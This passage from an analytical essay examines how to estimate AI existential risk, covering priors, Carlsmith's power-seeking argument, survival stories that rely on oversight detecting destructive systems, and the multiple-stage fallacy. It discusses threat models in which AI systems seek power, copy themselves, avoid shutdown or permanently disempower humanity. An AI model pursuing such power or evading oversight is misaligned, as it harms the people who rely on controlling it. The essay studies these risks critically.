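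King's trend also has problems. He admits that the curve he uses makes no predictions from 2047 onwards, the period Bob most wants predictions for. Commenters add that output could keep rising in a world run by machines for machines. They also point out that if an earlier disaster had ended the trend, nobody would be around to plot it. One commenter calls the trend essentially worthless for this reason, which is too harsh, because a very dangerous history would probably also have included near-extinctions that survivors could have recorded.

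The most important reply is that detailed arguments should mostly replace the heuristic. A warning's resemblance to past false alarms should matter less once a reader has examined the warning itself. How much less depends on how good the reader is at finding flaws. Suppose a careful reader would find a serious flaw in 80% of false warnings and in no true ones. Finding no flaw then has a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises a 2% probability that the warning is true to about 9%. If the reader would catch 99% of false warnings, the ratio is 100 and the probability rises to about 67%.

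King doubts that people are so good at this, because the Marxist arguments probably looked strong too. Even so, his estimate is far from Bob's. He thinks Yudkowsky's model of AI would imply a risk of about 99%, and that allowing for the failure of past theories lowers it to about 60%. Most of that 60% comes from cases where Yudkowsky's model is wrong and disaster happens for some other reason.

### How high a prior an argument needs

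The reader who started at 2% and found no flaw ended just short of 10%. The required prior is the lowest prior that an argument of a given force can raise to a stated probability. Its odds are the target odds divided by the likelihood ratio. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and dividing by a likelihood ratio of 5 gives odds of 1 to 45, or about 2.2%.

| Likelihood ratio | Prior needed to reach 1% | Prior needed to reach 10% | Prior needed to reach 50% |
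|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.05% | 0.55% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1% |

These figures are only arithmetic, but they turn a vague disagreement into a narrower one. A critic who grants an argument a ratio of 5 and still puts the risk below 10% must have started below 2.2%, and an opponent can ask which reference class supports that. A proponent who ends above 10% owes the same explanation for starting higher. The target matters as well. One member of the sceptical group in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues said that they regarded even a 1% risk as high, and for that target a prior of 0.2% is enough. (Whether priors should shrink as the stakes grow is a separate question, which belongs with Pascalian reasoning.)

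No argument can change a prior of exactly zero or one, because odds of zero, for or against a claim, stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by. Hahn and Oaksford think this reflects a real feature of argument, which is that it can't persuade someone who isn't at all willing to consider it. Very small priors have nearly the same effect. A sceptic whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Claire gave a probability of 0.0000001%, or one in a billion. An argument would need a likelihood ratio of over 100 million to raise that to 10%. It is hard to see what evidence about an unbuilt technology could justify that much confidence.

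### Whether to use numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use these probabilities in policy at all. They think the event has no suitable reference class, and that no theory lets us deduce its risk the way physics does for asteroids. Forecasters are left with their own judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". Narayanan and Kapoor cite a forecasting tournament reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In it, a fairly worried AI expert gave a probability of extinction at least 100 times that of a fairly unworried "superforecaster" (someone with an excellent record of predicting mostly political events).

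A good track record doesn't settle which forecasters to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second enormously exaggerates rare risks. Yet to be 95% sure that the first would score better, we would need around a hundred million forecasts on one standard measure and about a trillion on the Brier score. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by limiting the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification that doesn't depend on a hunch.

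Hickman (2024) replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for long-run and unique events can still be useful for policy. Hickman says that forecasts make people accountable by showing who predicts AI progress well, and that they work alongside scenario planning. This is a good reason to collect short-range forecasts, but a weaker reason to collect forecasts of extinction, because Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

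A stronger reply is that unreliable estimates can be too low as well as too high. A government that ignores them still has to decide what to do, and doing nothing makes sense only if the danger is small or the available precautions wouldn't help enough. Narayanan and Kapoor could insist that restrictions need more justification than inaction, which may be a sound principle for governments but isn't a reason to hold a low prior.

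Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that ignorance dominates here, and proposes giving more numbers instead of none. Lohn imagines a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three sides that nobody has seen. Going by the visible sides, the chance of a star is 1/3. But across all six sides, the evidence guarantees only a 1/6 chance, which Lohn calls Belief, and allows a chance of up to 4/6, called Plausibility. An expert's 25% for AI catastrophe could likewise reflect a Belief and Plausibility of 25% each, or a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. It would be useful to know which the expert meant, though the second pair gives a policymaker very little to act on.

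Nielsen makes a different objection to "probability of doom", that the outcome depends on what people choose to do. He has heard people at AI companies use the phrase fatalistically, as if their own decisions didn't affect the outcome. Stating the probability for a particular policy would help, because a single overall figure doesn't separate how dangerous the technology is from how well people will respond.

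### What keeps the two sides apart

Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether long discussion would narrow the gap between people's probabilities. In April and May 2023 they recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI, mainly safety researchers and others who knew the field. Over eight weeks the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. They read background material, argued online and had one-to-one calls every two weeks, in which each tried to summarise the other's view. They forecast whether, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, which excludes a loss of control that most people survive.

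The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had responded to AI, which had little to do with the sceptics' arguments.

The two groups' starting odds differed by a factor of about 330. If both had given every argument the same likelihood ratio, the arguments would have multiplied both groups' odds equally and left that gap unchanged. So the lack of convergence doesn't prove that anyone was stubborn. It is still a little odd, because learning that a well-informed person disagrees with you is itself some evidence. Karger and colleagues, whose earlier tournament had a similar result after four months of discussion, say that it would be puzzling if the participants were good Bayesians. *Reflections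 on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scientists who had collaborated with their opponents on other subjects, about 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Both groups also expected powerful AI, and thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes, including large falls in population or wellbeing, and the worried group gave 40%. Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the remaining dispute to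 starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group started from what has happened to less intelligent species.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring their estimates closer together. The best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find systems that could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold rise in the odds, but the median sceptic thought it only 1% likely. Learning the answer would, on average, close about 5% of the gap between a typical pair's estimates.

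People new to the subject change their estimates more readily than experts do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a Harvard event where Soares presented the case for extinction risk and Kestin raised objections. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the subject before, 60% gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. This is roughly what one would expect if the experts had already taken the arguments into account, since they should not count them twice. But the audience chose to come, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

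In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared optimists with pessimists about existential risk. The models found a specific point of conflict in 7,477 pairs of arguments. Of the root disagreements in these pairs, 40% were about what causes what, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and only 11% about values. For instance, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

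The guests on one podcast are not a random sample, and most of these pairs never debated each other. Language models also did the sorting, though two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked. Still, Koçak and colleagues largely agree with the smaller study that the dispute is mostly about how the world works and what will happen.

People who disagree about what causes what will often assign different likelihood ratios to the same evidence, as well as different priors. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. Such an argument could therefore carry real weight with one group and almost none with the other, even if they agreed on a reference class.

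## Linked premises and separate lines of support

The sceptics whom Rosenberg and colleagues studied distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps, with some reason, because every doubtful step is another way for the conclusion to fail. How much this matters depends on how the premises fit together. Linked premises support a conclusion only jointly. The standard case for AI catastrophe, for instance, requires an AI system to be very capable and to have goals that conflict with human welfare, because a weak system couldn't take over and one that wanted what people want would have no reason to. Convergent reasons each support the conclusion on their own, as when a suspect had a motive and also left fingerprints. Refuting one linked premise defeats the whole argument, but the fingerprints are still evidence against the suspect if the motive is ruled out.

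### The product rule and the weakest link

Suppose an argument has six linked premises. Someone gives the first an 80% probability, and gives each later one 80% on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. By the product rule of probability theory, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. An older principle, Theophrastus' rule, makes a conclusion as strong as its weakest premise, so the conclusion would instead be 80% likely.

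Walton and the philosopher John Pollock agree with Theophrastus. According to Hahn and Oaksford, both hold that besides deductive and statistical reasoning there is a third, "plausibilist" kind, which doesn't follow the probability calculus. Walton gives the example of a trial in which a claim and its denial both seem plausible. A small, weak man accuses a large, strong one of assault. It seems implausible that the small man would have attacked someone who could easily beat him, but also that the large man would have attacked someone so small in front of witnesses, knowing that they could accuse him.

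Hahn and Oaksford reply that the court must combine its conflicting evidence. They also suspect that Walton is mixing up two questions. "Did the large man hit the small one?" has two possible answers, so one can become more probable only if the other becomes less so. "Who threw the first punch?" has four: the small man, the large man, both at once, or nobody. Evidence that there was a fight makes "nobody" less probable, so it can raise both the probability that the small man started it and the probability that the large man did. Ordinary probability theory can therefore explain why both stories seem to gain support.

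Under Theophrastus' rule, a conclusion can never be stronger than its weakest premise. Their objection to the rule uses the electron tracks. Anyone who interprets a track as the signature of an electron must accept that electrons exist, so that interpretation can't be more probable than the claim that electrons exist. If the rule held, no track could make physicists more confident in electrons, and running the experiment would be pointless.

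This is a good objection to the rule that a conclusion is exactly as strong as its weakest premise. However, Hahn and Oaksford also state a looser rule, in which the conclusion can't be weaker than the weakest premise but may be stronger. The electron example doesn't refute the looser rule, but an example with dice does. A single roll of a die has an 83% chance of not being a six, but the chance of getting no sixes in six rolls is only 33%. The conclusion that none of the six rolls will be a six is therefore weaker than each of the premises about a single roll.

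The chance that all the premises are true can be no higher than the chance that the weakest one is true. If someone gives each of six premises an 80% chance of being true, without assuming the others, the chance that all six are true could be anything from zero to 80%. It is 80% if the premises are always true or false together. The product rule gives a single answer only because it uses conditional probabilities, which reflect how the premises depend on each other.

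If the argument is valid, the conclusion is at least as probable as all the premises being true together. The conclusion could also be true for some other reason, so its probability may be higher than the product.

### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

If the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, there is no point in multiplying their probabilities. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make this charge against a well-known version of the case, which they reconstruct roughly as follows:

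1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it (the singularity claim).
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated).
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means different things in them. In the singularity claim, it means general intelligence of the kind people have, but more of it. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to any given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

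They then try each meaning in both premises. If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons, so a system that thinks much better than people should be able to do the same. Someone brought up to care only about making paperclips might come to see that there are better things to do.

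If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument, the singularity claim becomes doubtful. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any human, but they don't threaten humanity because they have no information about the world outside the board. A Go program would be dangerous only if it realised that it could win by bribing its opponent or killing all humans. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could realise this couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

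Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent system could think about its goal, but until that goal changed, it would have no other standard to judge it by. A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would compare how many would result from keeping that goal and from switching to another, such as preserving ecosystems, and would nearly always keep the goal it has.

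Häggström imagines one odd exception, in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy the system and every paperclip it comes across unless the system adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The stronger AI also promises 10¹⁷ paperclips if the system does so. The system changes its goal, but only because this will lead to more paperclips.

He gives a similar answer about the Go program. It can consider the sentence "killing all humans is bad" as easily as anyone. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the sentence may be false, in which case a more intelligent system should be less likely to believe it. If "bad" means "reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering", the program may well believe the sentence without being motivated by it.

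This reply fails if ethics can motivate any sufficiently intelligent agent, whatever its goals. Häggström says that three things would have to be true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order, and philosophers dispute every part of it. He also admits that his reply is a bit circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal like maximising paperclips, which would be false if the Tall Order were true. Even if the Tall Order is true, people might not be safe. Bostrom has discussed the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure, in which case a superintelligence might replace human brains with something that feels more of it.

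As Müller and Cannon write the argument, each premise uses a different kind of intelligence, so the inference is structurally weak. No prior could make up for the change of meaning. But I think Häggström succeeds in repairing the argument, because Müller and Cannon's instrumental reading assumes that intelligence is narrow, and instrumental intelligence doesn't have to be. One of the definitions they quote, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, measures intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". A system could have that ability in the world at large, not just on a Go board, and still use it for a fixed end. If both premises use this meaning, it follows that a catastrophe is possible.

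The drawback of this repair is that the orthogonality thesis becomes a claim about what broadly capable systems can be like, and that claim could be false. People's habit of revising their goals is some evidence against it, but they may do this mainly because they have many conflicting desires and no single final goal, which is close to Häggström's own explanation.

The disagreement is then about how probable the Tall Order is. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. Someone who gives the Tall Order a 20% chance should put the risk at 8%. To put the risk below 1%, they would have to be more than 90% sure of the Tall Order.

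Häggström draws only the very weak conclusion that the risk isn't zero. He adds that he doesn't mean a tiny probability, and his own estimate for the next hundred years is around 10%, but he bases that figure on a separate book. The orthogonality thesis can't support such a number, because it holds only that a capable system could have bad goals and doesn't specify how often training will produce them. Müller and Cannon don't conclude that AI is safe. They think capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly, and they allow that someone may yet find a sound argument for existential risk.

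### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out a longer argument and assigned probabilities to its premises. In outline, the argument is that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are extremely capable at tasks that bring power, that plan in pursuit of goals, and that understand what power would let them do.
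2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do great damage (Carlsmith suggests over a trillion dollars' worth).
5. This will grow until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
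6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith made each premise conditional on all the earlier ones, so their probabilities can be multiplied. In April 2021 the product was about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Both figures predate ChatGPT, so they shouldn't serve as current estimates.

A product of six probabilities is sensitive to small changes in them. If all six premises had been equally probable, a result of 5% would have required a probability of about 61% for each, and a result of 10% about 68%. Few people could justify choosing one of these values over the other, yet the difference doubles the result. Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable" and wrote that he cared less about the number than about making the debate productive.

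The figure also covers only one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power because something is wrong with their goals. Someone could accept 5% for this route and a higher probability for AI catastrophe overall, because people might, for example, use AI to build terrible weapons. Anyone who counts a permanent, severe loss of human control as a catastrophe in itself can treat the sixth premise as true by definition.

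### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues instead ask how humanity might survive the next few thousand years, and they describe four "survival stories". In a technical plateau, AI never becomes extremely powerful because the science is too hard. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. In the oversight story, some systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

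Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the product of four probabilities of failure, each given that the earlier stories have failed. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins, where a single head means humanity survives.

Someone who gives each story a 50% chance gets a 6.25% probability of destruction. An optimist who gives each story 90% gets 0.01%, and a pessimist who gives each 10% gets 66%. Someone with more faith in alignment who gives the four stories 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, in the order above, gets about 22%.

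The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a difference in the chance of survival, which is 34% for the pessimist and 99.99% for the optimist. The error is easy to make, which is a reason to check whether "thousands of times more likely" refers to destruction or survival.

Cappelen and colleagues think that the probability of destruction is at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together a chance of at most 80% can put the risk below 5% only by being more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would succeed if extremely powerful AI did arrive. The arithmetic is correct, and it commits optimists to a definite level of confidence. But an optimist who is 90% confident that alignment or oversight would succeed can accept the arithmetic and still put the risk as low as 2%. The case for 5% therefore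 depends on Cappelen and colleagues' reasons for thinking such confidence unreasonable.

One of these reasons is that small risks accumulate. With a constant 0.1% chance of failure each year, oversight would have about an 86% chance of failing at some point in 2,000 years. If safety techniques improved so that the annual risk halved every twenty years, the total risk would be only about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that progress won't be so smooth, because new AI capabilities will sometimes arrive before the techniques to control them. That is a good reason to doubt a steady decline, but it doesn't establish how large the dangerous fluctuations would be.

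"AI Survival Stories" also says that its approach shifts the burden of proof to the sceptics, who must now explain how humanity will survive. Asking sceptics which story they believe is useful. But the approach changes the question people have to answer without supplying new evidence. Its mathematical form is the same as Carlsmith's, because "all four survival stories fail" is also a set of linked premises.

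### The multiple-stage fallacy

That change can alter the estimated probability of doom by a factor of about thirty, even if someone is equally sceptical both times. Suppose a reader doubts any specific story about the future and gives each one a 30% chance. If asked about four successive steps towards doom, the reader multiplies the four 30% chances and gets a 0.8% probability of doom. If asked about four survival stories, the reader gives each a 70% chance of failing, and multiplying those chances gives a 24% probability of doom.

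Further splitting can move the estimate in either direction without any new evidence about AI. The person who gives all four survival stories 50% gets a 6.25% probability of doom. Oversight requires people to detect a dangerous system and then disable it. If this person gives each of those tasks 50%, oversight falls to 25% and the probability of doom rises to 9.4%. If they instead add a fifth survival story at 50%, such as a lasting stalemate between rival AI systems, the probability of doom falls to 3.1%.

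In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warns against estimates of this kind. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave him a 50% chance of passing each. Once Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

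Trump's success alone doesn't show that 2% was unreasonable, and Yudkowsky grants that a low prior might not have been crazy. He objects that Silver probably didn't ask how likely the later stages would be if Trump had already won the earlier ones. Ignoring this kind of dependence can make an estimate of AI risk much too low. Suppose, for illustration, that controlling advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that catastrophe requires six failures. Each failure has a probability of 90% if control is hard and 10% if it is easy. Each therefore has an initial probability of 50%, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But the first failure is strong evidence that control is hard. It raises the probability of the second to 82%, and if the failures continue, the probability of each later one is nearly 90%. The correct probability of catastrophe is therefore about 27%.

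Yudkowsky describes two other mistakes. People forget that some of the listed stages may be unnecessary because there are other ways to reach the outcome. They also prefer moderate probabilities, so anyone can make an outcome look improbable by listing enough stages. If six stages really have a probability of 95% each, the product is 74%, but a cautious person who assigns 80% to each gets 26%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* observes that such estimates may be especially persuasive to readers who know about the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking a detailed story is more probable than one of its parts.

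The product rule is valid despite this criticism. If every probability is conditional on the earlier stages, the product is exactly the probability that all the stages happen. Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way goes too far. In a discussion of his post, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters did it all the time.

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate, using around thirty probabilities, of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), which describes Yudkowsky's three problems as a way to "screw up predictive modeling". One commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the name invites equivocation, because it could refer to the mistakes or simply to the use of several stages. This is a fair complaint, and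 a critic who says "multiple-stage fallacy" still has to find a missing condition, a missing route or a badly chosen number.

Carlsmith avoids the most basic mistake by stating his premises conditionally, and he discusses the problems of multi-step arguments in an appendix. He also says that power-seeking is only one of several worries about AI. But it is still hard to imagine that several surprising things have already happened and then change one's mind enough. This difficulty would tend to make his estimate too low if the same hidden facts make several of his premises true.

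The preference for moderate numbers can also make an estimate too high. If four steps to catastrophe each have a true probability of 10%, the correct product is 0.01%, but a reader who is unwilling to go below 30% for any step gets 0.8%. So the number of stages alone doesn't show that an estimate is too low. It also helps to estimate the same risk in two ways, once through the steps to disaster and once through the ways to survive. If the answers are as far apart as 0.8% and 24%, the reader should work out why before relying on either.

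### When arguments add up

A new convergent argument can seem to make the conclusion more probable even when it only repeats an earlier one. Suppose someone starts with a 1% probability of AI catastrophe and hears three arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the arguments are independent, the ratios multiply to 27, which raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 27 to 99, or a probability of about 21%. If all three make the same point in different words, the person should count it only once, which gives odds of 3 to 99, or about 3%.

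Most cases fall between these. A second argument that partly overlaps with the first might have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for someone who has already taken the first into account, and a third might have 1.2. The three together would have a ratio of 5.4 and raise the probability from 1% to about 5%. A listener therefore has to weigh a new argument by how much it adds to the ones they have already heard, because giving every argument full weight would count the overlapping evidence more than once.

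When an argument is theoretical, the evidence for its conclusion is that the argument still looks sound after people have examined it. Two arguments that rely on the same premise tend to look sound or unsound together, even if they use quite different examples.

Separate routes to catastrophe each contribute some probability, whereas separate pieces of evidence for the same claim multiply its odds. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI becomes powerful enough to be very dangerous, and that if it does, each of three routes independently has a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe. Each route then has an overall probability of 5%, and the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is about 12%. Adding more routes can never raise the total above 25%, because they all depend on AI becoming that powerful.

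### Ten arguments, but not ten pieces of evidence

AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* is a good test of this, because it collects ten lines of reasoning in one place. In brief, they are:

| Argument | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | Very capable AI systems will pursue goals at odds with human welfare |
| Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will be superior to humans |
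| Loss of control via inferiority | AI will make better decisions than people, so people will hand most decisions over |
| Loss of control via speed | AI will make events move too fast for people to steer them |
| Human non-alignment | AI will give some people the power to create a future that others would find catastrophic |
| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up and spread other dangerous technologies |
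| Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands the mechanisms inside these systems |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify kinds of competition that harm everyone |
| Large impacts | AI will change a great deal, and large changes tend to bring large risks |
| Expert opinion | Typical members of well-informed groups give the risk a probability such as 5% |

If all ten arguments were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 3, they would raise a 1% prior to 99.8%. That would be absurd, since even the people who compiled the arguments don't regard them as conclusive. AI Impacts warns that the arguments often don't describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence, and that some are about the same path to the same catastrophe. Its *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?* repeats the warning but judges that, on balance, the evidence points to a substantial risk.

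The arguments from competent agents, a second species and inferiority overlap the most. All three depend on the premises that AI will become much more capable than people and that greater capability brings control. If AI progress stopped well short of that, or if control depended mainly on something else, all three would fail. The black-box argument mainly supports one premise of the argument from competent agents, because developers who don't understand a system will find it harder to give it the right goals. It also has some force independent of that premise, since even a system without goals might fail in ways that nobody foresaw. The argument from large impacts is so general that it is hard to say what it adds once someone has considered specific impacts.

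Expert opinion is a special case, because many of the experts presumably formed their opinions by thinking about the other nine arguments. A reader who has weighed those arguments carefully should give the experts' verdict less additional weight than a reader who hasn't. (The experts may also have influenced one another, which is a further kind of overlap.)

The arguments from catastrophic tools and human non-alignment depend less on the others. Both would still apply if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, so a successful method for giving AI the right goals would answer the argument from competent agents but barely weaken these two. They do share the premise that AI will become very powerful. Evidence about that premise affects nearly every argument on the list, and would probably help an undecided reader more than an eleventh argument.

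The objections on the list overlap as well. One is that competence may not outweigh other forms of power. Against the second-species argument, AI Impacts notes that humans may owe their dominance to culture rather than to individual intelligence, and that elephants are much cleverer than beetles but haven't obviously dominated them. Carlsmith makes a similar point about chimpanzees, which are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. These are mostly versions of one good objection, that intelligence doesn't reliably bring control. Suppose this objection is strong enough to halve the odds of catastrophe. Someone who began at 10% should then go down to about 5%, but would end at about 1.4% if they counted three versions of it as separate objections.

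## Slippery slope arguments

A slippery slope argument is an argument against taking a first step because it will lead, through a chain of linked steps, to something much worse. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, divide it into four components: an initial proposal, an undesirable outcome, a belief that allowing the proposal will lead people to re-evaluate the outcome as acceptable, and a rejection of the proposal because of that belief.

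A plain warning about consequences does not involve the re-evaluation. The objection that legalising cannabis would give more people lung disease is a plain warning, because people would still consider lung disease as bad as they do now. A slippery slope argument against legalisation would be that attitudes to hard drugs would soften until cocaine became legal too.

The argumentation theorist Martin Hinton (2020) is stricter in *Slippery Slopes Revisited*. He thinks a slippery slope argument is distinctive only if accepting the first step commits someone to accepting the next, or leaves them with no defence against it. On this view, "Alice will get addicted to heroin because she smokes cannabis" is an ordinary claim about cause and effect. "If it is acceptable for Alice to smoke cannabis, it is acceptable for her to take heroin" is a real slippery slope argument because it concerns what a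 person can consistently accept.

In Hinton's scheme, a slippery slope argument has three premises: the proposal would break a principle that people have accepted until now, people need that principle to argue against worse proposals, and the worst of these is clearly undesirable. He applies the scheme to the argument that same-sex marriage will lead to marriages with close relatives or children. Same-sex marriage does break the principle that marriage is only between a man and a woman. But that principle doesn't rule out a man marrying his sister, so nobody needs it to object to such a marriage, and the argument fails.

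Few AI warnings are slippery slopes in Hinton's sense. People who say that humanity will gradually lose control are usually predicting that this will happen, not arguing that consistency will oblige anyone to accept it. Their warnings are closer to Walton's picture, in which people start out in control and lose it somewhere in a grey area, like a drug user sliding into addiction. Hinton objects that such an argument is just about material consequences and needs facts, and perhaps statistics, to support it. That seems right, but it is a reason to ask for that evidence rather than to reject the warning.

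### How much the first step adds

Corner and colleagues judge a slippery slope argument with decision theory, which weighs how probable an outcome is against how good or bad it would be. The argument is stronger the more probable the outcome is after the first step, and the worse the outcome is. Even a fairly improbable outcome can be a good reason to refuse, if it is bad enough. (How improbable it can be before this stops making sense is a question about Pascalian reasoning.)

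Suppose an AI company proposes to let AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, do its routine research. A critic warns of four further developments. The probabilities are invented for illustration, and each assumes that the earlier developments have happened:

| What happens next | Probability |
|---|---|
| Agents take over most AI research | 60% |
| Progress becomes too fast for people to follow | 50% |
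| People leave AI systems to check other AI systems | 50% |
| Systems with harmful goals permanently take control | 40% |

The product rule gives the whole chain a probability of 6%. But that figure overstates the case against the proposal if the catastrophe could happen without it. If the chance would be 5% anyway, because rival companies would automate their research, the proposal adds only one percentage point.

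Whether one percentage point is enough reason to refuse depends on the stakes. If the catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as the proposal is good, the expected harm is ten times the benefit, and the company should refuse. If it would be only fifty times as bad, the expected harm is half the benefit, and the company should go ahead. So two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about the first step if they differ on how bad the catastrophe would be or how good the proposal is.

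The strength of the argument also depends on who is deciding. One company's refusal achieves little if its rivals carry on. If all the companies could agree to refuse, the chance of catastrophe by this route might fall close to zero. The same chain would then be a stronger reason to refuse, because refusing would lower the chance by nearly six percentage points instead of one.

The 6% must also include every route to the outcome that remains open after the first step. If the 5% came from unrelated dangers that exist whatever the company does, the total after the first step would be about 10.7%, and the step would again add nearly six points.

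The first step may also be a sign that the outcome is likely without being a cause of it. Countries that legalise cannabis may already be relaxed about drugs, and so more likely to legalise cocaine whatever they do about cannabis. Corner and colleagues write that a slippery slope can, in one sense, be treated as a simple conditional probability, the chance of the outcome given the proposal. To decide whether to accept the proposal, though, we need to know how much the proposal itself changes that chance.

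### Experiments on slopes

Corner and colleagues tested whether people respond to probability and badness in this way. They asked 60 psychology students at Cardiff University to read four slippery slope arguments, about identity cards, voluntary euthanasia, newspaper supplies to a small shop, and postal deliveries to homes with vicious dogs. The researchers varied whether the text described a likely or an unlikely way for the slide to happen, and whether the outcome was moderately or very bad. In one version of the euthanasia argument, doctors would struggle to write clear guidelines and the outcome was "medical murder". In the mildest version, most patients were unconcerned, and the feared outcome was that some would feel their lives were less worthwhile.

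The students rated how convincing each argument was on a scale from 0 to 10. Both factors clearly affected the ratings, which were highest when the outcome was likely and very bad, and lowest when it was neither. Decision theory also predicts that badness should matter more when the outcome is more likely, but this effect wasn't statistically significant. Corner and colleagues suspect they had too few participants, and say they found the effect in later work.

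This is good evidence that people find some slippery slope arguments stronger than others, but it doesn't show that one decision would actually lead to another in any of them. The second experiment is more interesting because it tested a mechanism by which this might happen. Most everyday categories have no sharp boundary, so people judge new cases partly by their similarity to old ones. Accepting a borderline case can extend the category, and the next case then looks less extreme.

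Another 60 students read about a fictional dispute in Finland over which areas deserved protection for their natural beauty. An area qualified if it had an unusually high number of large animal species, but the students saw only examples of earlier decisions, with no exact threshold. Areas with 114 and 149 species had failed, and areas with 224 and 259 had passed. Some students then learned that an area with 194 species had also passed, while others learned this about an area with 218. Both groups had to decide about a new area with 179 species.

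Of the 15 students who knew that 194 species was enough, 11 protected the new area, compared with none of the 15 in the other group. The remaining 30 students rated a housing association's slippery slope argument that protecting the first area would lead to protection for the one with 179 species. Their average rating was 4 when the first area had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218, so students found the argument more convincing when the slide was more likely. However, the slide depended on the absence of a rule, and a published threshold of 190 species would have stopped it.

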